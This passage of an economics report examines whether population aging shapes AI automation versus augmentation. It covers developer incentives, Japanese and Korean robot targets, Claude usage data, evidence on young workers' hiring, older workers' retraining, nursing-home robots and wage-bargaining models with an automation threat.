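Developers also compare their models on benchmarks, standard tests that in many cases use human performance as the yardstick. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI chose 44 occupations, partly by their workers' total earnings. Professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. A model does well by completing the expert's task unaided. The comparison doesn't measure whether the model makes a novice more capable, which an employer who wants to keep staff may need.

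Wages are also the largest market available to AI developers. Workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year, a little over half of world output and many times what the world spends on software. Developers can earn some of that money by selling tools that assist workers and make them more productive. But a system that replaces workers is easier to sell, because the customer already knows what it pays them.

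AI developers also build tools for their own use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person and hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions. A developer that automates its own research can improve its models faster than its competitors, so each has a reason to automate programming, even though programmers are fairly young.

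At Anthropic, people's attention now limits what AI agents can achieve. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need to spend half their working week reading everything their agents produce. A company in this position will want agents that need less checking, which are also the agents that can most easily replace people elsewhere.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that incentives like these lead people to build too much AI that imitates humans and too little that extends what humans can do. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every task of the time, such as making pottery and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still an ancient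 standard of living, because most of the improvement since then came from things nobody could make at the time. Brynjolfsson concludes that augmentation can create more value than automation.

Brynjolfsson thinks too much effort goes into automation. Researchers see matching human performance as a clear and impressive goal, managers can replace a worker with a machine more easily than they can redesign a whole process, and governments often tax labor more heavily than capital. This focus on automation becomes a trap because people replaced by machines lose the power to demand a share of the gains. None of these incentives depends on a shortage of workers, so if Brynjolfsson is right, AI would lean toward automation even without population aging.

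Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can augment many other people. London's black cab drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets to get a license. Navigation apps automated that skill, which took away an advantage the taxi drivers had but allowed people without the training to earn a living by driving. So workers as a whole do not necessarily lose when a developer sets out to imitate a human skill. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the apps leveled differences in expertise, which helps some workers and hurts others.

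Another objection is that the Greek example assumes machines can do only what people already do. A system that outperformed people at research could invent new medicines and materials itself. That would weaken Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value, but it would strengthen the concern about power, because the economy would not need people for invention either.

AI that imitates workers also looks more attractive when the workers have retired and nobody has applied for their jobs. East Asian governments use this reasoning to justify spending on robots.

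### Governments that cite aging

Japan has linked AI development to aging most explicitly. On June 30, 2026, its industry ministry published a revised strategy that aims to deploy 10 million AI robots in 18 fields by 2040. The stated purpose is to counter labor shortages as the population ages and birth rates stay low, according to IT之家's *日本目标到2040年部署1000万台AI机器人，应对劳动力短缺* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, 2040'a kadar iş gücünde yapay zeka destekli 10 milyon robotu kullanmayı* lists manufacturing, infrastructure maintenance, nursing care and defense among the fields.

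The goal of ten million robots is twice the number in all the world's factories in 2025. Japan installed about 36,000 industrial robots that year and would need to add roughly 700,000 robots a year to reach the goal, although many of these may be smaller and cheaper than factory robots.

South Korea's industry ministry set a goal of one million robots by 2030 in its Fourth Basic Plan for Intelligent Robots (2024). China's motives are more mixed. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (2017) listed population aging among the problems AI should help with, but its main goal was for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2023 the Chinese industry ministry called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and compared their potential to that of computers, smartphones and electric cars. A government might want such an industry even if its population were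 not aging.

Budgets are a better sign of priorities than announced targets. Japan plans to give 1 trillion yen over five years to Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, NEC, Honda, Sony and others, to develop the AI that will run robots. IT之家 reports an allocation of 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026. The full sum equals 100,000 yen, or about $600, for each of 10 million robots. This can fund the software, but other buyers will have to pay for most of the robots.

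This funding is the clearest case of aging influencing the development of AI as well as its use, though aging is probably not the only motive. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) describes the model as homegrown, and a government may want such a model so that it depends less on American and Chinese suppliers. South Korea's 2024 plan assumed more than 3 trillion won of investment by 2030, but that figure combines public money with expected company spending.

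The number of robots at work so far is well below the targets. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes humanoids entering Japanese hospitals, factories and offices. One, on wheels, carried trays of dishes in a trial at a Nagoya hospital.

Shop owners in South Korea have automated without waiting for a national plan. The country had about 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, according to an official estimate in the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026). Their owners cite rising wages and difficulty finding suitable staff. The head of a company with eight unstaffed coffee shops, where a robot arm makes the drinks, complained that baristas in their early twenties are becoming rare. But many unstaffed shops don't need advanced AI because they rely on self-service and customers' honesty.

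### Do these governments want AI to assist workers?

Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) argue in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* that East Asian governments treat AI mainly as a way to augment scarce labor and move it to where it is needed. Most of their evidence concerns training. South Korea plans regional centers for teaching AI skills, and Taiwan subsidizes AI courses and cites aging as a reason for its workforce program. Singapore comes closest to augmentation in the economists' sense, because it helps employers redesign jobs around AI and helps mid-career workers retrain.

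Training people for new technology does not determine what that technology does. Some of the same governments are also preparing for AI to replace workers. South Korea is working on compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI, and the Chinese Communist Party's leadership has recommended an early warning system for AI's effects on employment. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang also acknowledge the risk of replacement, and note that politicians have paid less attention to it in physically demanding work, where demand for labor is greatest.

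The robots mostly automate tasks. A robot that carries dishes through a hospital does work that an aide would otherwise do, and an unstaffed café has no workers to assist. This need not hurt anyone. If the hospital cannot find enough aides, the robot may spare its nurses from carrying trays. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang seem to mean this by augmentation, in which machines make up for missing workers and the remaining workers move to better work. This is a reasonable description of training policy and of what governments hope for, but not of the robots themselves. Japan's headline goal is a number of machines, and it does not specify how they should help the people who work beside them.

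A government that wants to maintain economic output also has little reason to prefer augmentation, because a robot that fills a vacant post can raise output as much as a tool that lets the remaining staff do more. AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects that countries such as China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their working population by 2050, and that AI could make up for the loss. Krishna Srinivasan, one of the IMF's directors, said that "what matters is whether AI augments workers or automates jobs," but that choice matters more for how much of the income goes to workers than for total output.

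### How people use the same models

Anthropic regularly classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. Automation includes conversations in which the user only asks for corrections, and augmentation includes those in which the user asks Claude to check their work or uses it to learn. PPC Land reports that 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the website for individual users, were augmentation in February 2026. The share was 52% in November 2025, when 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

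Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026. But over the same period, Claude Code, an agent for programmers that splits each job into many small requests, grew to account for much of the traffic. The fall may therefore partly reflect this splitting, and businesses may not be delegating less.

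How much users delegate to Claude varies by product, according to the newest edition of the index, from June 2026. Anthropic (2026) rated how many decisions users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and found more delegation in Claude Code than in the chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. For a blog post, the typical user exchanged 13 rounds of messages in the chat products but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained even between conversations that used the same class of model.

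How people use a model is weak evidence of why developers built it, mainly because the same model can assist a writer in one program and replace most of the writer's work in another. A count of conversations also gives a two-minute question the same weight as an agent's full day of work. Customers also want AI both to assist them and to do some of their work for them. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

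The split is also a poor guide to hiring. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the results may not be typical. Still, a company whose employees always work with Claude step by step could hire fewer people.

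Differences between countries also don't support the idea that aging affects how people use AI. Anthropic reports that users in poorer countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they use it for. Poorer countries are mostly younger, so the opposite pattern would be more likely if scarce labor were the main reason people delegate work to AI. But differences in income or in who uses Claude in each country could be hiding an effect of age.

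### How much does aging explain?

Aging is probably one of the main reasons some countries use and invent more factory robots than others, since it accounts for about a third of the differences between them.

Aging may matter even more for care robots, because it increases the number of people who need care while reducing the number who are young enough to provide it. Researchers have measured the effect of aging on the invention of industrial robots but not care robots, so this is a judgment based on the nature of the work and on governments' stated motives. Still, Japan would probably not want 10 million robots if its population were not aging.

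Aging probably explains little about the development of general-purpose AI models. If the American population had stopped aging in 1990, developers in San Francisco would still have had competitors, benchmarks that reward models for matching experts, and the chance to earn part of the huge sum employers spend on wages. They would also have had customers in younger countries, where AI can replace workers even if no labor shortage has raised their pay.

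Aging may have more influence on the products companies build with these models. A general model can help run a care robot in Japan or answer customers' calls in India, but a company adapting it for either use has to consider which workers its customers lack. Noetra could provide an early test. If it builds models for care and factory work that American developers have neglected, aging will have changed what people develop. Its funding will owe more to a wish for independence from foreign suppliers if it only builds a Japanese version of existing models.

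## Does AI replace the workers who are becoming scarce?

*Old workers, young machines*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Rees (2026), finds that AI and robots substitute most readily for people in industries with young workforces, such as finance. It finds less scope for substitution in agriculture and health, which have older workforces and employ many people. Rees concludes that automation could offset the economic effects of an aging workforce, depending on which industries are aging.

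A country can therefore have enough automation in total and still run short of workers. In this invented example, AI does the work of 4,000 people, exactly as many as the country lacks:

| | Office work | Care work |
|---|---|---|
| Workers missing | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Workers whose tasks AI can do | 3,500 | 500 |
| Result | 2,500 too many | 2,500 too few |

The shortage of carers lasts unless 2,500 office workers, or young people who would have taken office jobs, go into care instead.

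In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, a shortage of workers encourages the automation of the jobs they would have done. But engineers must also be able to automate those jobs, and language models turned out to be good at office work first. If aging has had little influence on the development of general-purpose AI, as seems likely, there is no particular reason to expect AI's abilities to match an aging country's shortages.

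The mismatch is less clear within industries. A hospital employs billing clerks as well as nurses, and software can do much of the clerks' work. In Australia, clerical workers and tradespeople are older than average, while care and technology workers are younger, according to the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. AI could take over clerks' work there as they retire. An industry with an old workforce may also avoid a shortage if it needs fewer people anyway. Health is the clearest problem, because aging also increases the demand for care.

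### Why younger workers' tasks are easier to automate

AI can replace younger workers more easily than older ones. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* (André and Schief, 2026) estimates workers' exposure to AI by age, using the OECD's survey of adult skills. Total exposure, which counts both automation and augmentation, is highest in the middle of working life, but exposure to automation alone is highest among the young and falls rapidly with age. André and Schief attribute this fall to experience, which tends to complement AI.

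People in jobs with similar exposure to AI can face different risks. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, give legal assistants, lawyers and judges about the same exposure because all three find, read and write complicated texts. But a lawyer also meets clients and is responsible for the outcome of a case, so clients are less likely to accept AI doing that work unsupervised. Society is even less likely to accept unsupervised AI doing a judge's work. Pizzinelli and Tavares therefore expect AI to assist lawyers and judges, and to reduce demand for legal assistants.

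Among Americans with similar education, people aged 55 and over are more likely than younger people to have jobs that are highly exposed to AI and where there is a good chance that AI will assist them. The gap is somewhat smaller when all education levels are combined, because more young people have degrees and graduates are more likely to hold such jobs.

This protection may not last. Pizzinelli and Tavares took their exposure scores from a 2021 study that predates ChatGPT. Their measure of complementarity depends on what employers and customers will accept, and they may accept unsupervised AI more readily as it becomes more reliable. Developers are also aiming beyond junior work, since OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experts.

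### Are firms hiring fewer young people because of AI?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

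Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so this is not a general loss of jobs. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them more often. Fewer young people left their jobs than before, in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks. The relationship weakened with age. In occupations where users tend to work with Claude step by step, employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. They suggest that AI can more easily replace textbook knowledge than knowledge that comes from practice. For instance, a new claims handler knows the rules, while one with twenty years' experience also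 knows which claims deserve a second look. The link to automation is useful evidence, despite the limits of conversation logs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The most exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which figure is better. If universities mainly teach what AI does well, the control removes part of AI's effect, but if the pandemic hurt graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

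The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by 30. The end of the pandemic boom can account for 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17. ADP's customers also may not be representative of all employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and the 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

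In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether earlier downturns also reduced young workers' employment in exposed industries. They used public records from 21 states to measure how far employment in these industries had fallen among 22- to 24-year-olds, relative to other industries and to people aged 35 to 44. The relative fall was about 16% by late 2025. It was about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–2009 recession, both long before ChatGPT.

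So young people's prospects in these industries can worsen this much without AI. But in the earlier recessions, exposed industries lost workers in both age groups, whereas this time employment of 35- to 44-year-olds did not clearly fall. We would expect this if AI mainly replaced junior staff, but also if employers kept their current workers and stopped recruiting. Meng and Chen's estimate from a separate national survey is 12%, but it falls to about 2% when they weight every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

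### Evidence from France and Canada

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported similar changes in France in *Generative AI*, a paper for the Banque de France, the French central bank. Since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work than in others. Fewer permanent contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. French employers therefore seem to be keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners, as American employers are.

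In the French press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and concludes in its headline that AI replaces remote workers first. That conclusion goes too far, because a fall in hiring does not establish that AI now does the work. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can do, so it is hard to tell whether remote work or exposure to AI explains the fall. In the American payroll data, however, young people also lost ground in jobs exposed to AI that can't be done from home.

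The Canadian evidence is weaker. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. They could not tell whether recent changes came from AI, the recovery from the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. Total employment can also grow while employment among beginners falls, because beginners are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample.

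Computer programming provides some of the better evidence that technology is affecting employment. The French statistical office, INSEE (2026), found that employment in this industry had weakened over two years in both France and the United States while the value of its output kept rising. A fall in demand for software would normally have reduced output as well as employment. Even so, the French Treasury, DG Trésor, judged in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

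### Are these young workers scarce?

Young people are a shrinking share of the population in aging countries, so it might seem that AI is replacing exactly the workers who are becoming scarce. The evidence on pay and unemployment suggests otherwise. If employers had hired fewer young people because few were applying, they would probably have offered more to attract them, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay. (Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter in some of these jobs.)

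*The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labor market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find work. Neither study establishes that AI is responsible, but if employers were short of young applicants, fewer young people would be looking for work. For now, at least in North America, the fall in junior hiring looks more like a result of weaker demand for young workers than a response to a shortage of them.

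AI could still create a shortage later. Firms train most of their experienced staff by hiring beginners and starting them on simple work. If an insurer stops recruiting junior claims handlers because software does the simple claims, it will have fewer senior handlers in fifteen years, when many of its current ones have retired. Each insurer also has a reason to let its competitors train beginners and then hire them once they have experience. The shortage would matter less if AI could handle the difficult claims by then.

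### Why older workers find it harder to move

The mismatch Rees describes would do less harm if people moved easily from jobs that AI can do to jobs with shortages. Young people can choose a different career at the start. Older workers are less likely to lose their jobs, but those who do take longer to find another. Pizzinelli and Tavares find that in the United States between 2010 and 2019, college-educated men aged 21 to 34 took just under three months on average to find work, and those aged 55 to 69 took about two months longer. Older men also changed employer, industry and occupation less often, and the results for women are similar.

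As Engbom argued for Sweden, many older workers already have jobs that suit them. Their skills may also be specific to one kind of work, and retraining has less time to pay off. The consequences depend on how old people are when their industry starts to shrink. Pizzinelli and Tavares followed three generations of American men through the decline of manufacturing between 1980 and 2000:

- Among men born between 1935 and 1944, the share working in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points, and the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9.
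- Among those born in the following decade, manufacturing's share fell by about 3 points, and about a third of that shift was toward better-paid industries.
- Those born between 1955 and 1964 moved almost entirely into better-paid industries.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat. The oldest group was 56 to 65 by 2000, and if factory workers retired earlier than others, manufacturing's share would have fallen even without anyone changing jobs. Men in the youngest group would also have moved to better-paid work as their careers progressed, with or without automation.

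Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, models what this means for an aging workforce. People whose jobs disappear either retrain or eventually give up looking for work. If both happen at constant rates, the share who retrain is

r / (r + d)

where r is the rate at which people complete retraining and d is the rate at which they give up. Levy Yeyati assumes that r is 20% for younger workers and 12% for older ones, and that d is at least three points higher for older workers. If 5% of younger workers give up in each period (an invented figure), the result is:

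| | Complete retraining, per period | Give up, per period | Eventually retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger workers | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Older workers | 12% | 8% | 60% |

If older workers rise from 40% to 60% of those displaced, the share of all displaced workers who retrain falls from 72% to 68%, even though the training is as good as before. In the full model, fast automation makes this worse because too many people need retraining at once. The best speed of automation is about a third lower when 35% of displaced workers are young than when 75% are.

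The direction of this result follows largely from the assumption that older workers retrain less successfully, and the numbers depend on the rates chosen. The assumption is reasonable, since Levy Yeyati cites studies in which displaced workers over 55 were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely than middle-aged ones to find new work. Aging may therefore give employers more reason to automate while making it harder for the workforce to adjust. Levy Yeyati also points out that AI could reduce young people's jobs first, even if most of the people who leave work permanently are older.

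Someone who does move may not go where the shortage is. A 58-year-old insurance clerk who loses a job is unlikely to start lifting patients, and older workers tend to value jobs with less physical effort and the option to work from home. If the clerk retires instead, the country loses a worker without gaining a carer. AI could also lead older people whose jobs it assists to retire later. Pizzinelli and Tavares find that these jobs tend to be better paid and less physical, with more work from home, which might persuade people to stay. But the jobs also tend to be more stressful, which might discourage them from staying.

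### Robots in nursing homes

Since few people move into care, one might expect robots to replace the missing carers. Japanese nursing homes have used robots to watch over residents at night and to help staff lift them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studies how these robots affected staff. Homes with money or good managers may buy more robots and also hire more people, so the study uses regional differences in robot subsidies to isolate the robots' effect.

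Eggleston and colleagues found that nursing homes with robots employed more carers and nurses, and had less difficulty keeping them. The additional staff were on flexible rather than regular contracts, and robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses. The researchers suggest that these nurses earned less because their work had become lighter. Some nurses may be glad to work fewer night shifts even for less money, though others may have relied on the extra pay.

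*Robots and labor in nursing homes* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, followed nursing homes over time. Homes that adopted robots again had more staff and kept them longer, and they used restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. This is weaker evidence that robots caused the differences, because well-run homes may improve in several ways at once. Still, the better care suggests that homes did not use robots simply to manage with fewer staff.

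These robots automated some tasks, such as checking whether a resident had got out of bed, without replacing the person who did them. A sensor can detect a fall, but someone still has to help the resident up. Homes also had vacancies, so the time saved was useful for other work. The robots assisted workers because staff were scarce and the robots could do only part of the job, so the result may not hold for a robot that can do most of it.

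### Would humanoid robots change this?

A capable humanoid robot could wash, dress and lift residents, using the same beds and bathrooms as a human carer. These tasks are much harder than carrying trays through a hospital, because residents move unexpectedly and a mistake can injure them. A robot might therefore need a person beside it for years, during which it would assist staff more than replace them.

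Once a humanoid robot is reliable, its price matters more. Suppose one costs $30,000 a year to buy, maintain and supervise, and works 4,000 hours a year, which comes to $7.50 an hour. If it takes twice as long as a person to do the same work, replacing an hour of a carer's work costs $15. A care home that pays carers $20 an hour would save money by using the robot, whether or not it had unfilled jobs. It might still keep its staff if residents preferred them, or if the law required a minimum number of human carers.

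Such robots could do more of the jobs where workers are scarce, on farms as well as in care homes. Japan's plan for 10 million robots already includes nursing care. But Rees finds that agriculture and health also have older workforces. If robots replaced existing workers there as well as filling vacancies, the people who lost their jobs would more often be at an age when it is hard to find another.

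## Does automation weaken workers' bargaining power in an aging society?

In an aging society, workers gain bargaining power because other workers are scarce, and lose it as machines become able to do their jobs. If a care home pays its carers $20 an hour and a robot could do an hour of their work for $15, the managers have less reason to raise pay, even if they never buy a robot. But if the home has advertised the same vacancies for months, the carers know that it would struggle to find other people to replace them.

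The economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan make the best-known case that a shortage of workers will strengthen their bargaining power despite automation. In *Demographics will reverse three multi-decade global trends* (2017), they argue that employers gained an enormous number of workers when China and Eastern Europe joined the world economy. In 1990 those countries had 820 million people aged 20 to 64, compared with 685 million in the industrialized countries. Production moved to Asia, real wages in rich countries stagnated, and private-sector unions lost much of their power.

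Goodhart and Pradhan expect aging to reverse this. They argue that governments will have to tax workers more to pay for pensions and health care, and that scarce workers will be able to demand higher wages to make up for the taxes. Caring for people with dementia will also take many workers away from other jobs. They conclude that labor's share of income is likely to rebound. They expanded the argument into a book, *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020).

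Japan is the obvious counterexample, because its wages stagnated while its population aged. Goodhart and Pradhan reply that Japanese companies could still find plenty of workers abroad, so they moved factories overseas. Employment in Japan shifted to service industries, where there were enough workers to hold pay down. Companies will not have this option when nearly every advanced economy ages at once.

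So Goodhart and Pradhan's forecast depends on employers having no substitute for scarce domestic workers. In the 1990s employers could move production to China instead, and in the 2030s they could turn to AI. Goodhart and Pradhan listed robots among the risks to their thesis, but they thought most technological promises come true very slowly and saw progress mainly in repetitive factory work. They wrote this before language models could do office work.

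In a comment published with Goodhart and Pradhan's paper, Masaaki Shirakawa, a former governor of the Bank of Japan, recalls expecting in the late 1980s that an aging Japan would innovate and replace workers with capital. He calls this optimism naive in retrospect, which is a reason not to expect too much of machines. He was discussing growth, not pay, but workers stay scarce if machines fill few of the gaps in the workforce.

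### A wage bargain with and without a machine

Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for an employer and could get 40 a day elsewhere, which is the worker's outside option. If they fail to agree on a wage, the employer gets nothing. An agreement therefore makes them better off by 60 in total. If they split this gain equally, the wage is 40 + 30 = 70.

Now suppose a machine can do the same job for 60. If the talks fail, the employer can install it and keep 40. An agreement then adds only 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. The worker gets half of that on top of the 40 they would have without a deal, so the wage falls to 50. The employer doesn't install the machine, because the worker is cheaper.

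With a machine available, the wage is halfway between the worker's outside option and the machine's cost. If aging raises the outside option from 40 to 50, because other employers are short of workers too, the wages are:

| Cost of the machine | Wage if the outside option is 40 | Wage if the outside option is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | 70 | 75 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |

Aging raises the wage by 5 in every row, but the first machine lowers it by 20. When the machine costs 50 and the worker's outside option is also 50, the worker gets only what another employer would pay and so gains nothing from bargaining. If the machine cost any less, the employer would install it.

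The machine also limits how much a labor shortage can raise wages. If the machine costs 60, no employer will pay a worker more than 60, however scarce workers become.

Workers who are hard to replace lose the most from such a machine. In the example, the employer can't find anyone else, and the machine lowers the wage by 20. If applicants were plentiful and the employer could keep 30 by hiring one of them, the wage would be 55 without the machine and 50 with it, a drop of only 5. Automation can therefore take away the bargaining power that workers gain when aging makes them scarce.

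All this assumes the machine can do the whole job. A tool that raises the worker's output to 120 but can't work alone would raise the wage from 70 to 80.

### Do machines that nobody installs lower pay?

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, build this threat into a model of the American economy. A firm with an unfilled job automates it if the benefit exceeds the cost. Otherwise, the firm advertises for a worker, and it can still automate later if it doesn't find one. The option to automate later makes an unfilled job more valuable to the firm, so it can hold out for a lower wage. It also encourages firms to create jobs, because failing to fill one is less of a loss. The threat of automation can therefore lower pay and raise employment at the same time.

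In the model, automation becomes more attractive during a boom, just when low unemployment would otherwise let workers ask for higher wages. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018, in which the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuates about 40 times as much as real wages. The model reproduces this, but without automation the ratio fluctuates only about 9 times as much as wages. Because they fitted the model to these data, the match shows that the threat of automation could explain why wages barely rise in booms, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. In an earlier article, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019), they also conclude that automation contributed substantially to the fall in the American labor share, partly through this threat.

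The model does not include aging, but workers are scarce in an aging society, as they are in a boom. The model also fits the data much better when firms automate vacant jobs rather than jobs that people hold. Retirement creates vacancies, so a firm with an aging workforce can automate without dismissing anyone.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It compared American workers' wages with an index of how easily firms could automate each occupation, whether or not they had done so. Wages were lower in occupations that were easier to automate, and experience in those occupations raised pay by less. But many jobs that are easy to automate are also easy to move abroad, so automation may not be the only reason they pay less.

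Arnoud found a larger effect where more workers belonged to unions. However, Byambasuren's *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (2025) found that robots in Germany increased employers' power over routine workers where unions were weaker. Both could be right. If a union in the example wins three quarters of the gain from an agreement instead of half, the wage is 85 without the machine and 55 with it. Union members then lose 30 instead of 20, but they still earn more than workers without a union. The two studies also measure different things. Arnoud studies wages, while Byambasuren studies the share of the revenue from an additional worker that goes to that worker, which is 79 cents per euro at the average German manufacturer.

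Byambasuren found the effect in parts of East Germany where distance makes it hard for workers to change jobs. These workers have poor outside options, and the same may be true of older workers everywhere. Pizzinelli and Tavares found that older people who lose their jobs take longer to find new ones. In the example, a worker who could get only 30 elsewhere would earn 45 once the machine exists, even if younger colleagues had several offers. Some older workers may therefore gain little from the shortage of workers.

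Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, give outside options a larger role. They argue that technology, globalization and the decline of manufacturing reduced the American labor share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which they measure by how much workers lose when they lose a job. If they are right, a labor shortage that makes new jobs easy to find could offset some of the harm from automation.

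### Robots and workers in three countries

Studies of how robots affect workers have had different results in the United States, Germany and Japan. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that robots had no effect on total employment in Germany. Manufacturing lost jobs, but business services gained as many. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation, and manufacturing jobs declined because factories hired fewer young people. Labor's share of income still fell in the regions most exposed to robots.

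*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that Japanese industries and areas where robots became cheaper bought more of them and employed more people.

Demographics could explain this pattern. Germany and Japan have aged faster than the United States, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, robots do less harm where a shortage of workers has already raised wages. But the Japanese data begin in 1978, when Japan's working-age population was still growing, so a shrinking workforce can't explain the whole result.

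Labor institutions could explain it too. German employees have works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult about many changes, and large Japanese companies have traditionally avoided layoffs. Institutions more likely explain why German factories kept their existing workers and cut recruitment, because a labor shortage would have given them reason to keep hiring young people. The East German result also suggests that aging alone does not protect workers. Many young people left the East after reunification, and its population is older than the West's, yet robots strengthened employers there.

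Three countries are too few to separate the two explanations, especially as the studies use different methods. The Japanese study measures what happens when robots become cheaper, and the other two measure what happens where companies install more robots. Cheaper robots also help exporters sell more, and Japan exports many of the goods its robots make. A better test would compare regions that are aging at different speeds under the same labor laws.

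### Models in which AI raises wages

Some economists expect AI to raise wages in aging societies. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which people live longer, choose how many children to have, and save for retirement, while firms invest in AI as well as ordinary capital. A 1% rise in the amount of AI changes the wage by

(1 − α)s − ρs percent

where

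- α is the importance of ordinary capital in production (0.33);
- s is AI's share of the combined contribution of AI and labor (0.206);
- ρ is 1 − 1/σ, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI (how easily firms can swap one for the other).

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Yango sets σ at 2. The table below also gives the formula's results for other values of σ, keeping s the same.

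| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Wage change from 10% more AI | Change in the labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | none |
| 2 (Yango's choice) | 0.35% | −1.0% |
| 3.03 | none | −1.4% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.7% | −2.1% |

The finding that wages rise depends on the assumption that σ is below 3.03. Yango considers higher values implausible, since most estimates for capital in general are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. But those estimates describe equipment that mostly needed people to operate it. A system that can do an entire job alone is much closer to a perfect substitute for a worker, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

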